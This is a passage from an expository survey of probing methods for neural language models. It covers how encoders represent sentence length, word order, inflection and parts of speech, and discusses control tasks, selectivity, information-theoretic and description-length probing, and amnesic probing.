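| Whether one sentence follows from another | 75.9 / 47.3 | 71.7 / 87.3 | 73.8 / 29.2 |

Of the translation encoders, only the ConvNet scores lower on sentence length than its untrained version, as would be expected if training made encoders discard length. Both recurrent encoders finished somewhat or well above their untrained scores, so any decline during training followed an earlier rise.

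The scores fit the simpler explanation that length stays easy to decode when the training task requires it. An autoencoder has to produce as many words as it received, and an encoder trained to produce parse trees needs a tag for every word. These encoders have the highest length scores in the table. The parse-tree encoders also score best on several of the syntactic tasks, although they learned from the same parser that labelled those tasks.

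The negative correlation between length scores and performance on practical tasks may also be indirect. Across the 24 encoders in Conneau and colleagues' main results, the rank correlation between the length and content scores is about −0.55. If sentence encodings work better for sentiment or paraphrase tasks when the words are easy to recover from them, encoders with high length scores will tend to do badly whether or not encoding length itself does any harm.

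A later experiment on transformers only partly fits the correlations that Conneau and colleagues found. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained one copy of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on normal text and another on text with the words in each sentence shuffled. The normal model did better on practical tasks and had a lower length score (78.9% against 88.3%), as the correlations would predict. But its word-content score was also much lower (31.8% against 64.0%), while the correlations suggest it should be higher. Both scores were measured only at the final layer, where a model's vectors are specialised for predicting missing words.

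### Counting characters to break a line

The strongest evidence against the idea that good models discard length comes from a model that has to count characters. Much of the text language models train on has a fixed line width, as in emails, code and court rulings. To continue such text correctly, the model must predict a line break when the next word will not fit, but it receives only token numbers, which do not indicate how many characters each token has.

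*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. They probed for the number of characters since the last line break, including those in the current token.

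A linear probe on the vectors after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. By itself, this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because tokens average about four characters and the number of tokens since the last break would already predict the character count fairly well. The study doesn't report a token-count baseline. Classifiers trained to predict the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters.

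The linear probe's success also gives a misleading picture of how the model stores the count. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 characters form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. They would form a straight line if the count lay along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues explain that on a straight line, 150 values would either need some very long vectors or lie too close together to tell apart. A curve avoids this problem and can also be rotated, which the model's next step requires.

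That next step compares the count with the line width, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the count to align it, with a small offset, with the curve for the width. These heads respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. A single head can fail to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but combining several heads with different offsets gives a precise estimate of the space left. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word to determine whether to break the line.

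Two interventions support the claim that the model uses the count. Deleting the subspace that holds the curve made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. The researchers also edited the count directly, by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the one for another count. In one prompt with a 50-character line limit, the last line has reached 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum", so the model predicts a break. When they edited the count, the predicted break changed accordingly, even when they edited only the six dimensions of the curve.

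The team also found that they could disrupt the count. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", a marker that appears in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, shifted these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

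Before reaching these results, the team trained probes and edited vectors but made little progress. They say they were probing for "quantities different than the ones the model represents cleanly", such as a mixture of token position and line width. They had not yet separated line width from character count, did not expect the width to appear only at line breaks, and had started with probes that look for a single direction. They found the right quantities after using an unsupervised method that splits the model's vectors into components. A probe tests for the property the researcher thought of, so a mediocre score may mean that the model tracks a slightly different one.

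Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model to bring the curve closer to an ideal spiral, without using its actual line breaks as a training signal. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. This links the curve to line breaking in a second model, though less clearly than a direct edit does. Copying the improved geometry back into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed something else that mattered.

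Models also represent how much text they have yet to write. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), linear probes predicted how many tokens of an answer remained. For Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, the error was high in the early layers and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third of the network. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) controlled output length by scaling a few units in the second layer, without making the text less informative. So "length" covers several properties, and current models use at least some of them.

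### Models trained on shuffled text

A probe may easily find word order in a model, but order is so predictable from the words that the model might hardly need it. Sinha and colleagues built their shuffled models to test this. They moved every word in each training sentence to a new position, trained RoBERTa on the result, and then fine-tuned it on practical tasks with normally ordered text.

On average, the shuffled model scored only 3.3 points below the normal one. It reached 89.7% against the normal model's 94.5% even on PAWS, a paraphrase test whose sentence pairs share most of their words but in a different order. A model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency scored about 18 points below the normal model across the tasks. The team concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

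This conclusion has two limits. The shuffled model could learn about word order from fine-tuning on normal text, and when the team shuffled the fine-tuning data as well, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. The shuffled model also did badly on tests without fine-tuning. It chose correctly between a singular and a plural verb in sentences with a distracting noun 59.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the normal model and 50% for chance.

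Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argued in a reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, that the shuffled models had learned about word order after all. They ran normal sentences through the models and trained a linear probe on pairs of word vectors to predict which word came first. The probe scored 80% to 82% on the normal model, 65% to 72% on the shuffled one, and 50% to 53% on a model without position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's position.

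These scores don't settle the question, because position embeddings give the model each token's position directly. A probe may only be recovering this input, and the study did not report the same test on an untrained network with position embeddings.

The stronger part of the reply explains how shuffled text can teach a model about word order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into subword tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in sequence. This made it useful for the model to attend to neighbouring positions. In short sentences, shuffling also leaves some adjacent word pairs intact by chance.

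A third cue is that some words are more frequent in short sentences, as "thank" is in "thank you", so a word's identity is weakly related to where a sentence ends. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training small models on randomly drawn words. The position embeddings developed some structure when short and long sentences used different word frequencies, but none when sentences of every length used the same frequencies.

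On harder tasks, the effect of pretraining on shuffled text varied. It lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points on two reading and reasoning tests, about as much as on the earlier tasks, but by 8.1 points on a group of tests that depend more on context. One of these was WinoGrande, which asks which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. The score fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, and since chance is 50%, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Normal word order in pretraining thus helps little on tasks where the words alone nearly determine the answer, and considerably more on other tasks.

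Later studies tested how hard unusual word orders are to learn. In *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026), irregular word order made languages harder for models to learn, but reversing every sentence had little effect. A language's vocabulary was a better predictor of how much such changes affected learning than whether its word order was free or fixed. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on artificially distorted languages and found that larger models learned them better and were less sensitive to structural changes. Results from a model of RoBERTa's size may therefore not apply to much larger models.

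### When only order gives the answer

The words alone suggest who did the chopping in "The chef chopped the onion", but only word order shows that the onion is the subject of "The onion chopped the chef". Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, used this contrast to separate word order from word meaning. They trained probes to tell subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2 embeddings of ordinary sentences, then tested the probes separately on nouns in expected and unexpected roles.

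The probe's accuracy was high at every layer for nouns in their expected role. For nouns in an unexpected role, the probe predicted the wrong role from the early layers and could decode the correct one only from around the middle of the network onward. The average over all sentences does not show this change because most nouns in normal text have their expected role.

The team then swapped the subject and object of real sentences, so both versions contained the same words. In the higher layers, the probe classified both versions with high accuracy. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting whether a noun came early or late, they trained and tested probes on shuffled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Accuracy on the unexpected roles fell close to chance, even though the nouns were still near their original positions. BERT's higher layers therefore contain information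 that depends on exact word order, not only on the words or their rough positions. The study did not test whether BERT uses this information.

A property can be decodable from a vector and still have little influence on the vector as a whole. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that means the same and a version with the two people swapped. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the original sentence's vector was closer to that of the swapped version than to that of the passive version, but human participants judged the passive version to be more similar to the original.

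Denning and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to detect whether two sentences assign the same roles. They found little evidence of this information in the hidden vectors, though some attention heads in BERT captured it. The classifier's design may explain part of the failure, because its input was the difference between two sentence vectors. If a role lay along one direction, this difference would be near zero for matching sentences and either positive or negative for opposed ones, and no single threshold can separate zero from both. On a simpler task, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that linear probes on a large model's vector for the final full stop identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

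Current models can often do without normal word order in their input. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled all the words in worked reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and gave the result to models. The models reached accuracies of 62% to 90%, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. This is an easy test of whether models can do without word order, because the shuffled reasoning still contains every number from the original.

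Restoring an exact order is harder. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, scrambled fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean that each have only one correct order. Twelve widely used models, given no examples, often restored fewer than 35% of them. Four different characters have 24 possible orders, so random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time.

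## Inflection: number, gender, case and tense

Morphology is the structure of words. One part of it is inflection, in which a word changes form to suit its grammatical surroundings but remains the same dictionary word, as when "walk" becomes "walks" or "walked". Derivation creates a new dictionary word, such as "walker" from "walk".

A morphological feature is an attribute that takes one of a fixed set of values. Number can be singular or plural. Tense places an event in time. Case marks a noun's role in the sentence, such as subject, object or location. Gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must match, which is why "table" takes "la" in French. One word often carries several features. English "has", for example, is third person, singular and present tense (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020, *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*).

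The same feature can be easy or hard to predict, depending on where the evidence is. The ending of "dogs" shows that it is plural, but the number of "sheep" has to be inferred from nearby words such as "three" or "were". Predicting the tense of a main clause also requires information about sentence structure. "She knows they lied" is labelled present tense because its main verb is "knows", so a probe that relies on "lied" will get it wrong.

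### Redundancy within a sentence

Conneau and colleagues used different target words for training and testing, but a probe could still rely on the other words in the sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the sentence's most common tense. The target's number matches the sentence majority in 75.9% of the subject-number sentences and 78.7% of the object-number sentences.

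Averaging word vectors preserves this majority. Suppose that past-tense verbs have the value +1 in some direction of the vector space, present-tense verbs −1, and all other words 0. The average for a sentence of n words is then

(past verbs − present verbs) / n,

and its sign gives the majority tense. For "He says they lied and cheated", the result is (2 − 1)/6, which is positive, so a probe using this direction would wrongly label the main clause as past. Such sentences are rare enough that the method usually works.

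| Accuracy (%) | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 77.7 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
| Always answering with the sentence majority | 95.2 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Averaged word vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Untrained BiLSTM-max | 89.2 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| BiLSTM-max trained on translation into French | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

On tense, the translation encoder beats the averaged vectors by only 0.4 points. The best of the 24 encoders reached 91.5%, which is below what the majority rule would score, so an encoder could have achieved any of these results without finding the main clause.

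The scores for number are stronger evidence. Averaged vectors beat the majority rule on subject number, probably because verbs such as "was" and "were" also mark number. The translation encoder scores 8.2 points higher than averaged vectors for subjects and 9.3 points higher for objects. A more direct test would score the probe only on sentences where the target differs from the majority. About 480 of the 10,000 test sentences for tense meet this condition, and about 2,400 do for subject number.

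The averaged vectors also score above 85.0%, the study's estimated upper bound for tense. Sampling error may explain part of the excess, since the estimate comes from only 200 checked parser labels and is uncertain by about 2.5 points.

### What English cannot test

English lacks grammatical gender and most case marking, and its verbs have few forms. A probe trained on English therefore reveals little about whether a model can work out the grammatical features of a form it has rarely seen. This problem is common in languages with richer inflection, because one verb or noun can have dozens of forms.

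In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained recurrent translation systems on TED talks, froze them, and trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict each word's full morphological tag. This tag combines all of the word's morphological features. The Arabic data had 1,969 tags and the German data had 214.

For Arabic-to-English translation, the probe reached 67.7% accuracy with an encoder that treated each word as a single unit. Building the word vectors from characters raised this to 81.7%, close to the 84.1% of a dedicated Arabic tagger. For Arabic-to-Hebrew translation, using characters improved accuracy by 14.5 points overall and by 32.7 points for words absent from the training data. The prefix "Al-", the Arabic definite article, and the endings that mark plurals are visible in a word's characters even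 when the word is unfamiliar.

The team also trained systems to translate the same Arabic sentences into different target languages. English produced the best Arabic representations, followed by German and then Hebrew, even though Hebrew has rich morphology similar to that of Arabic. The team suggested that this was because the English system translated better. *The Lazy Encoder* (Bisazza and Tump, 2018) examined individual features while varying the target language and found no correlation between how accurately encoders captured source morphology and how well the systems translated.

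In the widest comparison across languages, *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) probed two BERT-style encoders, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which each cover about 100 languages. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages, each combining a language, a part of speech and a feature. Each task had 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, and no target word appeared in both sets. They included ambiguous forms such as "read", whose tense depends on context.

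For comparison, they trained a small recurrent network from scratch to predict the same labels from the sentence's characters. It averaged 85.0%, against 90.4% for multilingual BERT and 91.8% for XLM-RoBERTa. The last column below gives the share of the character network's errors that XLM-RoBERTa eliminates, which is Garg's U with the character network as the floor and 100% as the ceiling.

| Feature | XLM-RoBERTa (%) | Character network (%) | Share of errors eliminated |
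|---|---|---|---|
| Number of verbs | 97.0 | 95.1 | 0.39 |
| Number of nouns | 95.1 | 88.9 | 0.56 |
| Tense of verbs | 94.1 | 90.7 | 0.37 |
| Case of nouns | 91.4 | 78.9 | 0.59 |
| Gender of nouns | 88.6 | 78.9 | 0.46 |
| Gender of verbs | 88.5 | 87.8 | 0.06 |

XLM-RoBERTa is most accurate on verb number, but its advantage over the character network is largest on noun case. It scores almost the same on verb gender and noun gender, but a network with no pretraining does nearly as well on verb gender. Verbs that mark gender usually show it in their endings. A noun's gender is mostly fixed, and because the test nouns are new to the probe, the probe has to infer gender from their spelling, from words that agree with them, or from what the model learned about them in pretraining.

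### Finding the evidence in the sentence

Acs and colleagues then hid or shuffled parts of each sentence and retrained the probe. Hiding the target word lowered XLM-RoBERTa's average from 91.8% to 80.0%, hiding the two words on either side lowered it to 87.9%, and shuffling the context lowered it to 86.1%. The 80.0% average shows how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's features, but it also depends on the model's training. XLM-RoBERTa learned by predicting hidden words, so its vector for the gap may describe the word it predicts there.

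These averages conceal large differences between languages. Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian mark case with endings on the noun, and hiding the neighbouring words barely affected case scores. German marks case mostly on the article, and XLM-RoBERTa reached only 80.7% on the case of German nouns. In Hindi, much of the evidence for a noun's case comes after the noun.

The team used Shapley values to measure how much each position contributes. They divided the sentence into nine positions relative to the target and tested every combination of visible and hidden positions, which took 2⁹ = 512 experiments per task. A position's Shapley value is the weighted average change in accuracy when it becomes visible, taken over all combinations of the other positions. When the probe predicted the grammatical case of Hindi proper nouns, the next word accounted for over 70% of the total, while the noun itself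 had a value of −12%, meaning that seeing it lowered accuracy on average.

A probe on a decoder's vector for a Hindi name would therefore miss the best evidence for its case, even if the model handles Hindi well. Most tasks are less extreme. Across all 247 tasks, the target word contributed 54.4%, the preceding words 27.0% and the following words 18.6%. These proportions may not hold for languages in general, because the sample leans heavily towards European languages. Slavic languages alone account for almost a third of the tasks.

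### How many dimensions carry a feature

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked how many of a vector's dimensions a probe needs. Trying this with ordinary neural probes is slow: choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions one at a time would require training about 38,400 of them for a single feature. They instead modelled the vectors h for each value v of a feature as a multivariate Gaussian distribution, and used Bayes' rule to obtain the probability of each value:

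p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ p(h | v′) p(v′),

where the sum runs over all possible values v′. To drop a dimension from a Gaussian, one deletes its entry in the mean and its row and column in the covariance matrix. A single trained probe can therefore score any set of dimensions, and the team added the most useful dimension at each step.

Across 36 languages, about 35 dimensions of multilingual BERT's final layer captured most of what the probe could extract about a feature. For fastText word vectors, about 10 were enough. Two dimensions of BERT largely separated the English present tense from the past. The 733 BERT dimensions outside a set of 35 may also contain the information, since the method looks for one sufficient set and other sets may work almost as well.

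The same study gives a clear example of misleading accuracy. The probes for Latin averaged slightly over 65%, but always guessing the commonest value would also have scored 65% on average. The team therefore preferred normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a feature that the representation removes:

[H(V) − H(V | h)] / H(V),

where H(V) is the entropy of the feature's values. For Latin, this was close to zero.

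### Inflection in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. One probe predicted a word's inflection and another its lexeme, the dictionary word behind its forms ("walk" for "walked"). In English, linear probes for inflection stayed at about 90% to 100% accuracy in every layer. Lexeme accuracy began at 80% to 100% and declined with depth. It fell most in Turkish, from 95% to 25%, while inflection accuracy there stayed at roughly 80% to 90%. Part of the contrast may come from the tasks, because there are far more lexemes than inflectional categories and many lexemes are rare.

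Li and Subramani also measured selectivity, using control labels assigned at random to each word form. It was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the early lexeme accuracy. But a word form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe can solve both the real task and the control by recognising the form. Selectivity would then be low even if the model stored lexemes perfectly. The inflection result is more informative, because many different words share a label such as "plural".

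They also added the average difference between two inflections to a word's vector, for example to turn a past-tense form into one ending in "-ing". Their probe's prediction usually changed as intended. They did not test whether the model's own output changed, so this shows only that the probe responds to the added difference.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, went further and changed what a model wrote. They first asked whether models represent a feature such as plural once for all languages or separately for each. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, had found mixed evidence of shared representations in multilingual BERT. Probes trained on seven languages recognised nouns well in six others, but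 not adjectives.

Brinkmann and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. For each language and grammatical feature, they trained a probe and found the 32 components that most affected its predictions. Languages shared up to half of these components, and one component was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages in the study that have grammatical gender.

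Removing every component shared by at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. These probes received the sum of all the token vectors in a sentence, so the redundancy problem applies to them too. They can detect that a sentence contains plurals without identifying which words are plural.

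The team then raised the value of a single component while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They fed the finished translation to the unmodified model and checked whether the probe's label had changed. Raising one component was often enough to change the translation's tense, number or gender, and other features rarely changed with it. This is evidence that the model uses these components. However, changing some features required raising more than one component, and the values often had to be higher than any that occur naturally, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some components that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the model's text.

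### When a translation has the wrong tense

An earlier study of translation, *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT* (Vanmassenhove, Du and Way, 2017), found a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what a model writes. It used a difference between English and French. English "He made dinner" can describe a completed event or one in progress, while French normally uses the passé composé for the first and the imparfait for the second. Strictly speaking, this is a difference of aspect (how the speaker views an event), not tense, because both forms refer to the past.

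Researchers labelled short English sentences from film subtitles by the tense in their French reference translations. They trained a logistic regression on the vectors from a neural translation encoder. On 2,000 test sentences, it predicted the French tense with 90.95% accuracy, compared with 64.55% for always choosing the more common tense. The system's translations had the reference tense in only 79.05% of cases. The researchers concluded that the decoder, the part of the system that writes the translation, loses some tense information.

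Their own counts weaken this conclusion. The translations missed the reference tense about 419 times, but used the other of the two tenses in only 143 of those cases. The remaining 276 or so may contain a third tense, or a verb missing from the team's list of accepted translations. Of the translations that clearly used one of the two tenses, about 91.7% matched the reference, slightly more than the probe achieved.

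The team also built harder test sets by excluding verbs that strongly favour one tense. By the same calculation, the translations score 4 to 5 points lower than the probe on two of these sets. On the hardest set, which contains only verbs that appear in the two tenses about equally often, the translations score 79.8% and the probe scores 77.1%.

The probe had only two possible answers, while the translation system could output any words. A fairer comparison would also limit the translation system to two options, by comparing the probabilities its decoder assigns to two French sentences that differ only in tense.

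## Parts of speech

A part of speech is a class of words that behave alike in sentences, such as nouns, verbs or determiners ("the", "a"). A tag set is a fixed list of such classes, and tagging means giving each word one label from the list. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English, uses 45 tags. Some also mark inflection, so "dog" and "dogs" get different tags. A tagging score on this set therefore partly measures how well number and tense are identified. The Universal Dependencies project uses 17 broader tags for all languages.

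A word's part of speech can depend on the sentence it appears in. In "They can fish", "can" is normally an auxiliary verb and "fish" a main verb, but if the sentence is about cannery workers, "can" is the main verb and "fish" a noun. In "a can of fish", both are nouns. A word type's usual tag is the one it takes most often, which for "can" is auxiliary verb, so a list of usual tags mislabels "can" in "a can of fish".

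*MBT*, a paper on an automatic tagger, counted 13% of word types as ambiguous in two million words of the Wall Street Journal. These types include many common words and make up 76% of the running text. But an ambiguous word can strongly favour one tag. "Once" appears 330 times as an adverb and 77 times as a preposition or conjunction, so always tagging it as an adverb would be right 81% of the time. The standard baseline for taggers gives each word its most common tag. In *Feature-Rich Part-of-speech Tagging for Morphologically Complex Languages* (2019), a version of this baseline that used a dictionary reached 94.4% accuracy on Bulgarian, although the dictionary covered every word in the test text.

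### From tagging accuracy to a claim about the model

Probes tag words very accurately, and it is tempting to conclude that the model represents parts of speech. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A probe on the model's vectors tags words in new sentences with about 97% accuracy.
2. The probe did not do this by memorising a tag for each word type.
3. Nobody could do nearly as well from the words alone, without their context.
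4. So the model's vectors group words into grammatical classes, according to their role in the sentence.

The main objection to the second step is that a probe can memorise words and their tags. The Penn Treebank's training set has about 950,000 words, so most words in the test set also appear in it.

The third step is also weak. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model with two layers above its context-free word vectors. Accuracy on parts of speech was 93.7% with the context-free vectors alone and 97.5% with the first layer. The first layer closes 60% of the gap between 93.7% and perfect accuracy, but that gap is only 6.3 points.

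### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it labels that it can learn in no other way. Their control task has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for every word type, choosing each tag as often as it occurs in real text. "Dog" might become an adverb and "the" a plural noun.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test data.
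3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test words also occur in the training data, and that the most common arbitrary tag covers 13% of the text. A probe that memorises perfectly gets the arbitrary tags of those 950 words right. If it guesses the most common tag for the other 50, it gets about 6.5 more right, for a total of 95.65%. If it scores 97% on real tags, its selectivity is only 1.35 points. A second probe that scores 97% on real tags and 70% on arbitrary ones has a selectivity of 27 points. Memorisation is less likely to explain the second probe's 97%, because that probe is worse at memorising.

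Hewitt and Liang compared probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on arbitrary ones. Shrinking that layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on real tags, so the larger probe had far more capacity than the task needed. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, did not reliably help.

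The larger probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because of the final "-s". The linear probe made this mistake less often, but it was worse at telling adjectives from nouns that modify other nouns.

Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The "untrained" row below gives results for a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained context-free vectors. All three probes are linear.

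| Representation | Real tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, while selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe there predict both real and arbitrary tags. This explains the numbers well, but it doesn't mean that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity rises whenever a layer loses information about word identity, even if its information about tags stays the same or declines slightly.

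Control tasks remain in use, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but a highly selective probe could still give every word its usual tag if word vectors already cluster by part of speech before the model adds any context. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far, for parts of speech, in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

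A low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe whose accuracy was 74.48% on arbitrary tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe can learn arbitrary tags only because the vectors identify the words, so its score on them depends partly on the vectors, whereas the control assumes that it depends on the probe alone. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) avoids arbitrary tags and instead compares a probe's accuracy on words seen in training with its accuracy on unseen words.

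### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question the whole aim of finding out how much a representation "knows" about tags. They measure what a vector R reveals about a tag T by their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the vector. The model computes R from the sentence S. Computation can lose information about the tag but cannot create any, so

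I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If different sentences always produce different vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vector, so the vector contains as much information as the sentence. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that transformers have this property, with or without training. A perfect probe would therefore extract the same information from any such model, and its score would measure a property of the language instead of the model.

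Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate how much information a representation holds about part of speech should use the best probe they can find, however complex. They see no difference between a probe that extracts the tag and one that "learns the task". One representation differs from another in its ease of extraction, meaning how readily a limited probe with limited data can find the tag. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not offer one.

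They also criticise control tasks. "Love" may be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the control removes the ambiguity that makes context necessary. A look-up table is the best solution to a control task, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But learning words is partly memorisation, so it is not obvious why a probe should be penalised for memorising.

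Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore context, in 11 languages. The estimated information about tags was higher for BERT in only five. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. fastText left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. The researchers take such small gains to show that parts of speech are a poor test of what context adds. The gain looks larger when compared with the uncertainty that fastText leaves, since BERT removes 41% of it.

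In several languages, including Turkish and Finnish, BERT scored below fastText. This cannot happen with perfect probes, because a BERT vector also identifies the word. The shortfall comes from imperfect probes and limited training data, so even these estimates partly measure ease of extraction. The comparison is also between one model for many languages and vectors made separately for each language.

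### Scoring the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov turned ease of extraction into a number. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors for a text, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes

−log₂ p bits.

A tag to which the probe assigns probability 0.5 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message also needs bits to convey it. The total number of bits is the description length, and a shorter description length means that the tags follow from the vectors by a simpler rule.

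There are two ways to pay for the probe. In the variational code, Alice sends its weights, and weights that need little precision cost little. In the online code, she sends the tags in blocks. The first block, 0.1% of the data, uses equal probabilities. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the tags sent so far and use them to encode the next block. For 45 tags, the total is

t₁ log₂ 45 − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(tags in block i + 1),

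where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples soon makes the remaining blocks cheap.

Voita and Titov used the large probe with two hidden layers, which Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. The table gives variational code lengths in kilobits.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real / arbitrary tags (%) | Code length, real / arbitrary tags |
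|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

On the context-free vectors, the probe is more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, so its selectivity is negative. A word's context-free vector is enough to determine its arbitrary tag, but not whether "can" is a noun in a given sentence. The code for the arbitrary tags is nevertheless 64% longer than the code for the real ones, because the probe has to store many separate associations. Across ten probe settings for these vectors, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

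Code length also ranks ELMo's first layer above its second, which agrees with accuracy but not with selectivity. The accuracy ranking is less reliable than the code length ranking because it reversed with a different random seed, while the difference in code length remained large.

On a second dataset, the description length was 483 kilobits with context-free vectors, 273 with an untrained network above them, and 209 with ELMo's trained first layer. The untrained network thus achieved about three quarters of the reduction just by mixing in the neighbouring words, and training accounted for the rest. Description length still depends on the kind of probe, how it is trained and the amount of data, and it does not show whether the model uses the tags.

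### Removing the tags

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's vectors and checking how well the model could still predict words. To remove part-of-speech information, they trained a linear probe to predict part-of-speech tags and then removed the directions that the probe relied on. For example, if a probe used only the first number of each vector, (3, 2) would become (0, 2). They then trained a new probe on the altered vectors and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common tag.

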